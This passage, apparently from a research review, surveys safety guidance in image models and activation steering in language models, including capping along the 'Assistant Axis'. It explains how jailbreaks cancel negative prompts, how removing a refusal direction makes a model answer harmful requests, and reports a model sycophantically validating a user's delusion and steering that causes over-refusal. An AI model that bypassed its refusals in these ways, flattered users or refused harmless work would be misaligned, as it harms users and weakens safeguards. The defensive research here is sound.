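The derivation from Bayes' rule carries over because subtracting the predicted noise moves the picture in the direction that raises its log probability fastest. The difference between the two predictions therefore shows which changes would make the picture fit the prompt better.

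Guidance makes an image match its prompt more closely, even when the prompt asks for something harmful. In *SafeCFG*, Pan, Zha and colleagues (2024) ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts from I2P, a collection meant to elicit inappropriate images. A detector found nudity in 11% of the images made without guidance and in 61% of those made at guidance strength α = 7.5.

Developers can't easily avoid this by turning guidance off, because ordinary pictures would get worse. Researchers usually measure image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They generate thousands of pictures from the captions of real photographs, then run both sets through Inception, an image-recognition network. FID compares the average and spread of the network's internal features across the two sets. A lower score means the generated pictures, as a group, look more like the photographs. In the same experiment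 by Pan and colleagues, FID improved from 30.3 without guidance to 9.3 at α = 1.5, then worsened to 14.2 at α = 7.5.

FID scores are comparable only within one study. Three studies of safety guidance report scores of 14.16, 16.71 and 20.50 for the same model, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Why a constant push damages harmless pictures

Negative guidance, in its simplest form, pushes every picture away from the unwanted concept with the same strength. If the software pushes away from nudity while a user asks for a boy on a skateboard, the subtraction affects pose, background and colour as well as clothing, because the predictions for the two descriptions differ in all of these. It can also remove something the user wants when the two prompts overlap, as a prompt for a portrait of a woman does with a negative prompt for a nude woman. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature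 Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) therefore subtracts only the part of the negative signal that is unrelated to the user's prompt.

Pan and colleagues measured the side effects of Safe Latent Diffusion, a 2023 method that adds guidance away from unsafe content and has four strength settings. The table compares two of those settings with SafeCFG, their own method, on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

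| Method | Images with nudity | Images with violence | FID on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 61% | 46% | 14.16 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 23% | 36% | 15.89 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 6% | 14% | 21.03 |
| SafeCFG | 4% | 14% | 14.60 |

SafeCFG keeps most of the quality by varying the push with the prompt. A small added network reads the user's prompt and produces a substitute for the empty prompt. For harmless prompts, Pan and colleagues trained this network to leave the unprompted prediction unchanged, so ordinary guidance continues. For harmful ones, they trained it towards a different target:

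substitute prediction = 2 × noise with prompt − noise without prompt

Using this target in the guidance formula reverses the sign of the difference, so the software steers the image away from the harmful prompt. A higher α then makes the image safer instead of more harmful.

The results may be optimistic, because training and testing both used prompts from I2P and the main comparison includes no jailbreaks. When Pan and colleagues used SafeCFG to remove the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso, it also changed pictures in other artists' styles, about twice as much as the medium version of Safe Latent Diffusion did (0.34 against 0.18 on a standard measure of visual difference).

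### How a jailbreak can cancel the push

A jailbreak for an image model may look like a string of random words and never mention nudity. It works if the network's noise prediction resembles the one it would make for a plain request for nudity. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, explain why this defeats a negative prompt. If the user's prompt and the negative prompt produce the same prediction, the difference between the predictions is zero, so guidance adds nothing and the model draws the picture that the negative prompt describes. They call this guidance collapse. By their measure, the two predictions were very close in 39% of cases for jailbreaks and 10% for harmless prompts.

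Increasing α does not help when the difference is zero, because α only multiplies that difference. When the difference is small but not zero, a higher α can amplify what remains of the attacker's influence. Raising the guidance scale from 7.5 to 20 increased the attack success rate from 18–35% to 42–58% on three sets of jailbreaks for nudity, and FID worsened from 18.3 to 25.3.

Jain and colleagues made two changes. They add the difference between the two predictions to the unprompted prediction, so if that difference collapses, the model produces an unprompted picture instead of a nude one. They also adjust the noisy picture at each step to bring the two predictions still closer together, which removes more of the attacker's influence. This adjustment weakens quickly as the predictions move apart, so it should not affect most harmless prompts.

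On the same three sets of jailbreaks, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity 85–94% of the time without a defence and 1–2% with both changes. Starting from the unprompted prediction, without the second change, reduced this to 4–12%. On another 1,000 jailbreaks, the success rate was 96% without a defence, 44% with an ordinary negative prompt and 17% with the full method. FID was 16.7, 18.3 and 17.4 respectively. Violence was harder to suppress, and half of those attacks still succeeded. All of these jailbreaks came from earlier research, so the results don't show how well the method would work against prompts designed to beat it.

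The good FID scores also barely reflect the damage to some harmless prompts. When Jain and colleagues suppressed ten kinds of object one at a time, an image classifier almost never recognised the suppressed object, but its accuracy on the other nine fell from 78% to 56% on average. An ordinary negative prompt did about the same damage, while two methods that edit the model's weights did almost none.

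### Asking a second model what is in the picture

A separate model can look for unsafe content without relying on the difference between two prompts. Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, return to an explicit classifier, this time to push away from a concept:

safe probability ∝ P(picture | prompt) ÷ P(unsafe | picture)^λ

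Here λ sets the strength of the push. The method is called energy-based because the logarithm of the unsafe probability acts as an energy, a penalty that the software is designed to reduce. At each step, the software estimates what the finished picture will look like and asks a model that can read images whether it contains nudity or sexual content. The safety signal is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". If "Yes" is more likely, the software calculates how to change the picture to lower this difference and moves the picture that way. Otherwise it leaves the step unchanged.

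On four sets of attacks against Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method cut the share of unsafe images from 68–95% to 1–12%, while FID rose only from 20.5 to 21.1. Generating an image took 10.3 seconds, up from 4.0. A faster version uses CLIP, a model that scores how well text and images match. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, this version cut the share of unsafe images from 57–70% to 14–22%, but FID rose from 29.0 to 56.3. Tan and colleagues call the loss of quality slight, which is hard to accept when FID nearly doubled. The images still matched their captions about as well as before, so the damage was probably more to their appearance than to their subject.

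According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), some newer generators that need only a few denoising steps, including FLUX Schnell, have a guidance strength fixed during training, so developers cannot adjust it. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance* notes that ordinary negative prompts can become less effective in few-step generators.

### What too strong a push does to text and images

Moderate guidance often improves text and images, but strong guidance makes both worse. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat and Hilliges, 2024) describes how strong guidance makes images less varied, oversaturates their colours and adds unrealistic details. In text, strong guidance reduces variety and accuracy. Sanchez and colleagues tested a small code-writing model and found that its first attempt was correct 11.0% of the time without guidance, 11.8% at α = 0.1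 and 8.6% at α = 1. Given 100 attempts per problem, the model solved 22.0% of problems without guidance but only 17.6% at α = 1, because guidance had removed some unusual but correct answers. On mathematics problems, strong guidance still produced answers in the required format, but more of them were wrong.

These failures share the same arithmetic cause, which is that guidance goes beyond the prompted prediction, and a large enough α takes the result outside anything the model would normally produce. In an image, the error affects colour and texture directly and can build up from one step to the next. A language model still has to choose real tokens, so its output may look normal to a casual reader even when the reasoning has gone wrong.

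The remedies also differ between text and images. A plausibility cut-off works for text, but a denoising step has no list of candidates to shorten, so image researchers change the guidance itself. Sadat and Hilliges reduce the part parallel to the prompted prediction, because they identify this part as the source of oversaturation. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, instead reduce the build-up of redundant information in an image's broad, slowly varying features. They report fewer artifacts on models up to Stable Diffusion 3.5.

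## How does activation steering work, and how reliably?

Activation steering usually adds the same precomputed vector to the model's activations whatever the user asks, whereas in contrastive decoding and guidance the adjustment depends on the text so far. Activation steering therefore works only if the behaviour corresponds to much the same direction in each new conversation as in the examples used to compute the vector.

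### From paired examples to a steering vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) set out what became a standard recipe in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They tried it on seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting changes to one's goals). The recipe has four steps:

1. Collect questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. A question about corrigibility asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and the options are "(A) Yes" and "(B) No".
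2. Run the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter appended, and record the activation at one layer, at the position of the letter.
3. Subtract the activation for the opposite answer from the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour, and average these differences over all the questions. The result is the steering vector v.
4. While the model writes, replace the activation h at that layer with h + αv, for every token after the user's prompt.

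Averaging removes differences that vary from question to question. Suppose activations had only two numbers. For one question, the two answers give (4, 7) and (1, 6), a difference of (3, 1). For another, they give (2, −3) and (−1, −2), a difference of (3, −1). The average is (3, 0), because the first number differs by 3 both times and the differences in the second cancel out. Steering with α = 0.5 adds half of this average, so an activation of (2, 5) becomes (3.5, 5).

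The answer letter also differs within each pair. Unless "A" and "B" stand for the behaviour about equally often, the vector will partly encode the letter.

Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer to choose where to steer. Steering had the largest effect at layer 13 and its neighbours in Llama 2 7B, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version. The table shows the probability, averaged over 50 new questions, that the 13B model gave to the answer matching each behaviour when steered at layer 13.

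| Behaviour | α = −1 | No steering | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| Hallucination | 42% | 54% | 78% |
| Survival instinct | 28% | 35% | 63% |
| Refusal | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Sycophancy | 56% | 63% | 60% |

Sycophancy is the exception, because adding its vector slightly lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer on multiple-choice questions. The same method did affect sycophancy in at least some written answers. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the 7B model praised the idea with α = 2 and objected with α = −2. Multiple-choice scores can therefore be a poor guide to a vector's effect in conversation.

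Steering often added to the effect of a system prompt. A prompt encouraging survival instinct raised the 13B model's score from 35% to 52%, and adding the vector raised it to 78%. But for refusal, the prompt alone reached 95%, and adding the vector lowered the score to 92%. Larger multipliers made the written answers worse, so Panickssery and colleagues kept them small.

### Why the middle layer can fail

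Many researchers steer near the middle of the network, but this doesn't suit every concept. An added vector changes the output only if the remaining layers turn it into higher logits for the right tokens. Billa (2026) tests for this in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to an earlier layer. If the correct answer is already the most likely token there, the concept lines up with the model's output.

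Billa tested Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, on tasks such as arithmetic and naming the country a capital belongs to. At layer 15, a small trained network could often recover the answer from the activations, but the logit lens never could. Difference-in-means steering had no effect at the middle layers and worked only at late ones, around layer 22. The information was present earlier, but in a form that steering couldn't use by adding a single direction.

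The logit lens also predicted which concepts steering could affect. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, its best score at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards a particular continent raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the change was typically below one point.

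Unlike steering these factual concepts, steering refusal at the middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B did work. Billa attributes this to the almost perfect separation of the two sets of examples at that layer. The main experiments cover only single-token answers. A cautious tone or a persona has no single correct token, so it is less clear how well the logit lens would predict steering for most safety-related behaviours.

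### Extracting the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal vector, known as the refusal direction, from different requests rather than from two answers to the same question. They read the activations at the chat-format tokens between the request and the model's answer, by which point the model has processed the whole request.

They computed a difference in means at every layer and at each of these token positions, then compared these candidate directions on further requests. The best candidate had to remove refusals when they erased it and cause refusals when they added it, while changing little else. They found such a direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

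The token position where the vector is extracted affects what it represents. *Minionese* describes later research that extracted a harmfulness direction at the request and a refusal direction at the tokens after it, and found that the two work separately.

A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while it complies. *Minionese* (2026) also describes evidence that many directions can control refusal in the same model. The difference-in-means direction is therefore one effective way to control refusal, but it probably doesn't fully explain what determines whether the model refuses.

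### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount. Projecting out a direction sets every activation's component along that direction to zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) explains why neither method gives full control over refusal.

The projection of an activation on a direction measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Suppose harmless requests have an average projection of 1 on the refusal direction and harmful requests an average of 6. The difference in means is 5 units long. Adding the full difference moves one harmless request from 2 to 7, where the model would probably refuse, and one harmful request from 7 to 12. The result depends on where the request starts, so the model can refuse one prompt and answer another at the same α.

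Projecting the direction out moves both requests to 0. Zero on this scale doesn't mean "no refusal", just as zero degrees Celsius doesn't mean "no heat". It is lower than the value for the average harmless request, and the model may rarely or never have such activations in normal use.

Marshall and colleagues combine the two operations in a method they call affine concept editing:

edited h = h − component of h along v + average component of the harmless examples along v + αv

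In the example, α = 0 moves both requests to 1, the harmless average, and α = 1 moves both to 6, the harmful average. On Llama 3 8B, setting α = 0 made the model answer a request to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and setting α = 1 made it refuse to give career advice. Control was nearly complete only at slightly more extreme values, −0.5 and 1.5.

The correction mattered most for a chat model from the RWKV family, which uses a recurrent network instead of a transformer. Projecting out the refusal direction made the model produce random characters. Affine editing with α = 0 suppressed refusal and kept the text readable.

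Complete control over refusal has a drawback for safety, because a model that refuses everything is useless. Developers usually want the model to keep distinguishing between requests, which requires an intervention that leaves most activations unchanged.

### The Assistant Axis

The best evidence that such an intervention can work comes from research on the characters that chatbots play. Developers train a chat model to act as a helpful assistant, but it can also play a pirate or a ghost, and some jailbreaks work by giving it a character who would comply with anything. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates the usual assistant from these other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

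They listed 275 roles, wrote five system prompts for each with the help of another model, and asked every version of every role the same 240 questions. This gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model identified the answers in which the model had really taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of those answers. They did the same for 1,200 answers in which the model acted as itself. The axis is a difference in means:

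Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation across fully played roles

A separate analysis by Lu and colleagues supports the idea that the Assistant Axis is important. They looked for the directions along which the roles differ most, without specifying where the assistant was. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. It was similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

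Adding the axis as an ordinary steering vector changed behaviour as expected. When the researchers told Qwen to be an economist and steered it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so refusals rose only slightly.

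Models can also move along the axis without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The researchers call this movement persona drift.

Moving activations away from the assistant end of the axis isn't harmful in itself. Qwen's activations were at a similar distance from that end when it played an angel and when it played a demon, but it gave harmful answers more often as the demon. Across many roles, distance correlated moderately with harmful answers, at 0.39 to 0.52. However, Qwen very rarely gave harmful answers when its activations were near the assistant end. This is a reason to keep activations from falling too low on the axis, but not to push them higher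 when they are already near the assistant end.

### How activation capping works

Activation capping does this by setting a minimum, τ, for the projection on the axis:

capped h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and h·v is the projection of the activation onto it. If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, then h·v − τ is −3. The minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, then h·v − τ is 2, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary addition of 3v would raise the first projection to 5 and the second to 10.

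Capping a single layer wasn't enough, so Lu and colleagues capped several neighbouring layers at every token. They compared different positions, numbers of layers and values of τ. The best results came from capping layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, with τ set to the 25th percentile of the projections in the role-playing data for both models.

That value was also close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. Some of those answers must fall below it, so capping probably changes many harmless conversations a little. The test of side effects is therefore important, even though the method does not change high projections.

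Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 combinations of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks, which cover following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The emotional intelligence result matters because holding a model to a businesslike persona could easily make it worse at responding to feelings.

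Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so cutting that rate by 60% would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of the answers harmful.

### A conversation with and without capping

Lu and colleagues also replayed whole conversations with the same user messages and capping switched on. In one conversation, a simulated user pressed Qwen about whether it was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but its projection on the axis fell as the user kept insisting that something more was happening. When the user mentioned that family members were worried, Qwen replied that the user was not losing touch with reality but "touching the edges of something real". It then called the user a pioneer.

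With capping, Qwen discussed AI consciousness in a more measured way, did not endorse the user's theory and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. A refusal filter probably wouldn't have caught the original exchange, because the user never asked for anything forbidden. But a replay can't show how the user would have reacted to the calmer answers, because the user's later messages were replies to the original ones.

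The evidence has other limits. The researchers chose the capping settings using the same kinds of jailbreaks and benchmarks that produced the main result, so the 60% figure may be somewhat too high. All the jailbreaks relied on personas, the kind of attack the axis should handle best. AI models played the users in the long conversations. None of the tested models was a frontier model, and the researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning mode.

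Persona drift does occur in stronger models. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured it in long coding sessions with 23 frontier models from 10 organisations, and found that neither the model family nor the level of reasoning predicted its size. Some models drifted almost immediately, others only after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Lu and colleagues saw little drift in coding conversations, perhaps because theirs were much shorter and involved other models. A single reminder of the intended role largely restored the assistant's usual manner, so developers should compare capping with a well-timed reminder before adopting it.

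The axis is also just one possible measure of how much a model is acting as an assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction from assistant and role-play activations, but uses it only for measurement and doesn't treat it as the unique direction for the assistant persona.

### Does a vector work on every input?

Steering can improve a model's average behavior yet have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on many inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) was among the first papers to measure this. It tested Contrastive Activation Addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

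For each question, they subtracted the logit of the opposite answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour. They did this at seven values of α between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope measures how well steering works on that question. If the logit differences are −1, 1 and 3 when α is −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 2. If the differences are 2, 1 and 0, the slope is −1, and steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

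The slopes varied widely within every dataset. For corrigibility, most clustered around a fairly high value, while those for preferring immediate rewards tended to form two separate groups. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions, meaning that steering had the opposite of its intended effect. A negative slope doesn't always change the answer, because a logit difference that falls from 5 to 4 still favours the same option. But a developer who wants to use steering as a safeguard can't ignore a large group of inputs on which it pushes the model the wrong way.

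Some of the variation came from the layout of the questions. The corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, while a vector for self-awareness worked better when the matching answer was A. Whether that answer was "Yes" or "No" also mattered in many datasets. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters and words in their examples, but that wasn't enough to remove these biases. The biases should matter less in ordinary conversations, which have no answer letters, but they show that a vector's effect can depend on features unrelated to the behaviour.

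Tan and colleagues then added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompts. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for safety work, which often aims to produce behaviour the model doesn't show on its own.

### What predicts failure

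In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for signs in the examples that steering would be unreliable. They tested Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of the same kind. Steering moved the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Steering may be less reliable when the examples disagree. In the earlier illustration, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) both point roughly the same way as their average, (3, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.95. If they were (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, their average would be (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 to each difference and so would match neither example well. In the experiments, datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

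Braun and colleagues found that steering also tended to be less reliable when the activations from the two sets of examples overlapped more. To measure the overlap, they projected all the activations onto the line through the two sets' averages and divided the gap between the averages by the typical spread around them. A gap of 2 with a spread of 0.5 gives a score of 4, which means the sets hardly overlap, while the same gap with a spread of 2 gives a score of 1, which means they overlap a lot. A developer can calculate both measures from the examples before steering the model.

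Rewording the examples helped little. The researchers tried seven prompt formats, including ones with explicit instructions or five worked examples, and none clearly worked better than the others. The formats sometimes produced very different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 (almost unrelated directions) to 0.86.

Collecting more examples may not help much either. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets, usually with a similarity above 0.95 to a vector from 500 pairs. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for some behaviours. The results fit this explanation, but examples that don't consistently bring out the behaviour could produce the same warning signs. Both studies also used only one model, from 2023,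 and multiple-choice questions.

### Vectors that pick up the wrong difference

A steering vector can also capture differences between the two sets of examples that are unrelated to the behaviour. If most examples of the behaviour are about cooking and the contrasting ones are not, the difference in means will contain a cooking direction, and steering will add it to every answer. Differences in style, formatting and length can cause the same problem.

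In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested how topic imbalance in the examples affects steering. For ten concepts, they built one set of examples with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% came from a single group of topics. They tested a variant of difference in means that subtracts the average activation across all the concepts from the average for the target concept. With the skewed examples, its score for steering quality fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. The resulting vector mostly represented the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the planted topic direction.

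Their remedy compares the target concept with many others. It finds directions along which activations vary a lot for the target concept but little for the others, then keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along those directions. This should mostly remove topics that appear across many concepts, without anyone having to label them. With the skewed examples, the method lost only 12% of its score, and the resulting vector's similarity to the topic direction was 0.07.

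Xenos and colleagues also compared the method with six other forms of activation steering on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The tests covered topics, personality traits, emotions and truthfulness, and the new method scored highest of the seven in all 12 combinations of model and test. A plain instruction in the prompt was better at steering towards a topic, scoring 0.97 against 0.78 on Llama, but the new method beat prompting on the other three tests.

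The gap was largest in long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3 8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% to 10% with ordinary difference-in-means steering, which led the model into repetitive loops. The share fell from 93% to 80% with the new method and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. This experiment used only five concepts, and none of the comparisons measured refusals or resistance to jailbreaks. It is still unclear how much of a refusal vector the same filtering would remove, since the harmful and harmless examples usually differ in topic as well as in danger.

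## What does steering cost in fluency and ability?

Even a steering vector that captures exactly the right behaviour will damage a model's output if the push is strong enough. A strong push moves activations far from those the model produced in training, to values that the later layers never learned to handle. Contrastive decoding and guidance also damage output when they push token probabilities too far. Studies disagree about how much steering harms fluency and ability, largely because they use different strengths and some tests can't detect the damage.

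### Why weak steering costs little

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out how the cost grows with α in a simplified language model that has learned its training text perfectly. They measured the cost as cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that actually come next. (Perplexity is e raised to this number.) For a small α and a difference-in-means vector:

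increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × V × α²

One unit of steering raises some logits and lowers others. V is the variance of these changes across the likely next tokens, averaged over many contexts. A vector that raised every logit equally would have a V of zero and would not change the next-token probabilities.

Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and one unit of steering raises the wanted token's logit by 1 and lowers the other's by 1, so V is 1. At α = 0.1, the wanted token's probability rises from 50% to 55% and cross-entropy rises by 0.005. At α = 0.2, the probability is 60% and cross-entropy is 0.02 higher than without steering. Doubling the strength about doubles the gain in probability but quadruples the rise in cross-entropy. The rise is small at first because a perfectly trained model already predicts its training text as well as it can, and small changes near an optimum have little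 effect on cross-entropy.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same pattern near zero in real language models, using a million tokens of web text. They conclude that steering always hurts overall performance, but this applies to predicting ordinary text, not to every task. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains came from the particular direction and not from small disturbances in general.

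### What happens when the push is too strong

Very strong steering can make a model ignore its prompt. A transformer rescales its final vector to a standard length before converting it into logits. Suppose two prompts produce the activations (3, 4) and (−2, 5), and the steering vector is (1, 0). Adding the steering vector with strength α = 100 gives (103, 4) and (98, 5). Scaled to length 1, these are about (1.00, 0.04) and (1.00, 0.05), so the two activations are now almost identical.

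Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the steering strength α grows, the logits of a real transformer approach a fixed set of values, whatever the prompt. At α = 200, the most likely tokens under a vector for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". A model that gives the same few tokens the highest probability at every step will tend to repeat itself.

As steering strength increases through the intermediate range, most tokens related to the target behaviour become more likely, then less likely as a few of them come to dominate. Unrelated tokens peak at lower strengths. Between these peaks, the model favours the target behaviour but still has a normal variety of words to choose from.

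In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation for why strong steering makes a model's answers worse. They assume that a model's usual activations lie in or near a limited region, and that its later layers become less reliable as activations move away from it. Curves based on this assumption closely fitted their measurements on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. As steering strength increased, the models' preference for the target grew steadily and then levelled off. Their ability to write a coherent, relevant answer was best near zero strength and declined in both directions. Scaling up a weight change learned through fine-tuning produced similar curves, so the trade-off isn't unique to steering. The close fit supports the explanation, but the researchers did not map the region itself.

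The useful range of steering strengths can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports a test on Qwen3.5-27B in which vectors meant to cause harmful behaviour were added at 16 layers. At a steering strength of α = 1, all 313 answers were coherent but only one was harmful. At α = 3, 63 answers were coherent, and at α = 5, four were.

Increasing the steering strength can also stop increasing the target behaviour. When *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B towards fear, sadness or less toxic text, the effect levelled off while perplexity and repetition rose sharply. The strength at which a model loses coherence also depends on the target. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B lost coherence sooner when steering amplified an extreme persona than when it suppressed one. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) suggests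 a reason: steering has to move the model further from its normal output to produce behaviour that the model rarely shows unaided.

### How researchers find a usable strength

The usual approach is trial and error with a minimum standard for coherence. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a typical search:

1. Choose two candidate layers from earlier research, here layers 16 and 20.
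2. Try every whole-number strength from 1 to 5 at each layer, with five test questions for each combination.
3. Keep the combination that produces the most of the wanted trait with an average coherence score of at least 75 out of 100.
4. Search around that strength in steps of 0.1, up to 0.5 in either direction, with the same coherence requirement.

Five questions are enough to rule out settings that produce gibberish, but not to detect a failure that affects one answer in fifty. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output breaks down, then choosing the best value below it that keeps the rise in cross-entropy within a fixed limit. In their theory, the best value varies with the prompt, so any fixed strength α will be too weak for some inputs or too strong for others.

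A steered model can also lose ability while still meeting a coherence requirement. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty or compassion while a malicious system prompt asked for the opposite. They required the steered model to keep at least 90% of the coherence it had under a good system prompt. Adding a fixed vector at every token met this requirement and restored much of the wanted behaviour, but it lowered scores on MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

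Steering was also sensitive to the choice of layer. For compassion, layer 29 worked best, but at high strengths coherence collapsed beyond layer 30. In ten-turn conversations, fixed steering made the model repeat itself more and gradually lose coherence. Developers who tune α on single answers may therefore choose a value too high for a long conversation.

### Refusal steering with a sparse autoencoder

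The clearest evidence that safety steering can damage unrelated abilities comes from *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Microsoft and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. They steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already received extensive safety training.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features seem to correspond to recognisable topics or behaviours. The dictionary for Phi-3 Mini's sixth layer had 24,576 features, of which 32 could be active at a time. The autoencoder learns features without contrasting examples, so the developer has to work out afterwards which ones affect the behaviour they want to steer.

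O'Brien and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini for instructions for making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. The researchers strengthened candidates from this set and tested them on 250 other requests. Feature 22373 increased refusals most consistently.

To steer with the feature, they "clamped" it, which means holding it at a fixed value c:

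steered h = h + (c − the feature's current value) × the feature's direction

The clamp value c therefore plays much the same role as α. The researchers chose c = 10 as a compromise between safety and usefulness, and c = 12 for developers who put safety first. They tested with single requests from WildGuard, which includes disguised harmful requests, and with Crescendo, a jailbreak that builds up to a harmful request over several turns. All figures below are percentages.

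| Measure | No steering | Safety prompt | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard requests refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Safe WildGuard requests refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Safe XSTest requests refused | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
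| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Steering made both kinds of attack less successful, but at clamp 12 the model also lost more than half its accuracy in school mathematics. It got more questions wrong even in harmless subjects, and the researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the drop. On MMLU it scored 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and chose answer C far more often than any other.

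The damage doesn't seem specific to refusal. O'Brien and colleagues also strengthened a feature that made Phi-3 Mini write about Western philosophy, and benchmark scores could fall even further than with refusal steering. In one answer, the model wrote that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Refusal steering did similar damage to Llama 3.1 8B. A clamp of 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests from 60% to 80%, but lowered accuracy on MMLU from 68% to 59% and on GSM8K from 79% to 61%.

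The WildGuard figures also show why a higher refusal rate is weak evidence of better safety. Without steering, the model refused unsafe requests 52 percentage points more often than safe ones. Steering made it refuse more of both, but the gap fell to 50 points at clamp 10 and 28 at clamp 12, so the model had not become better at telling them apart. The safety prompt left the gap almost unchanged, at 51 points, and stopped slightly more Crescendo attacks than the stronger clamp, with almost no loss on the benchmarks. Steering was much better at stopping single disguised requests, so a developer worried mainly about those might still accept some of its side effects.

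### Decoding and activation methods compared

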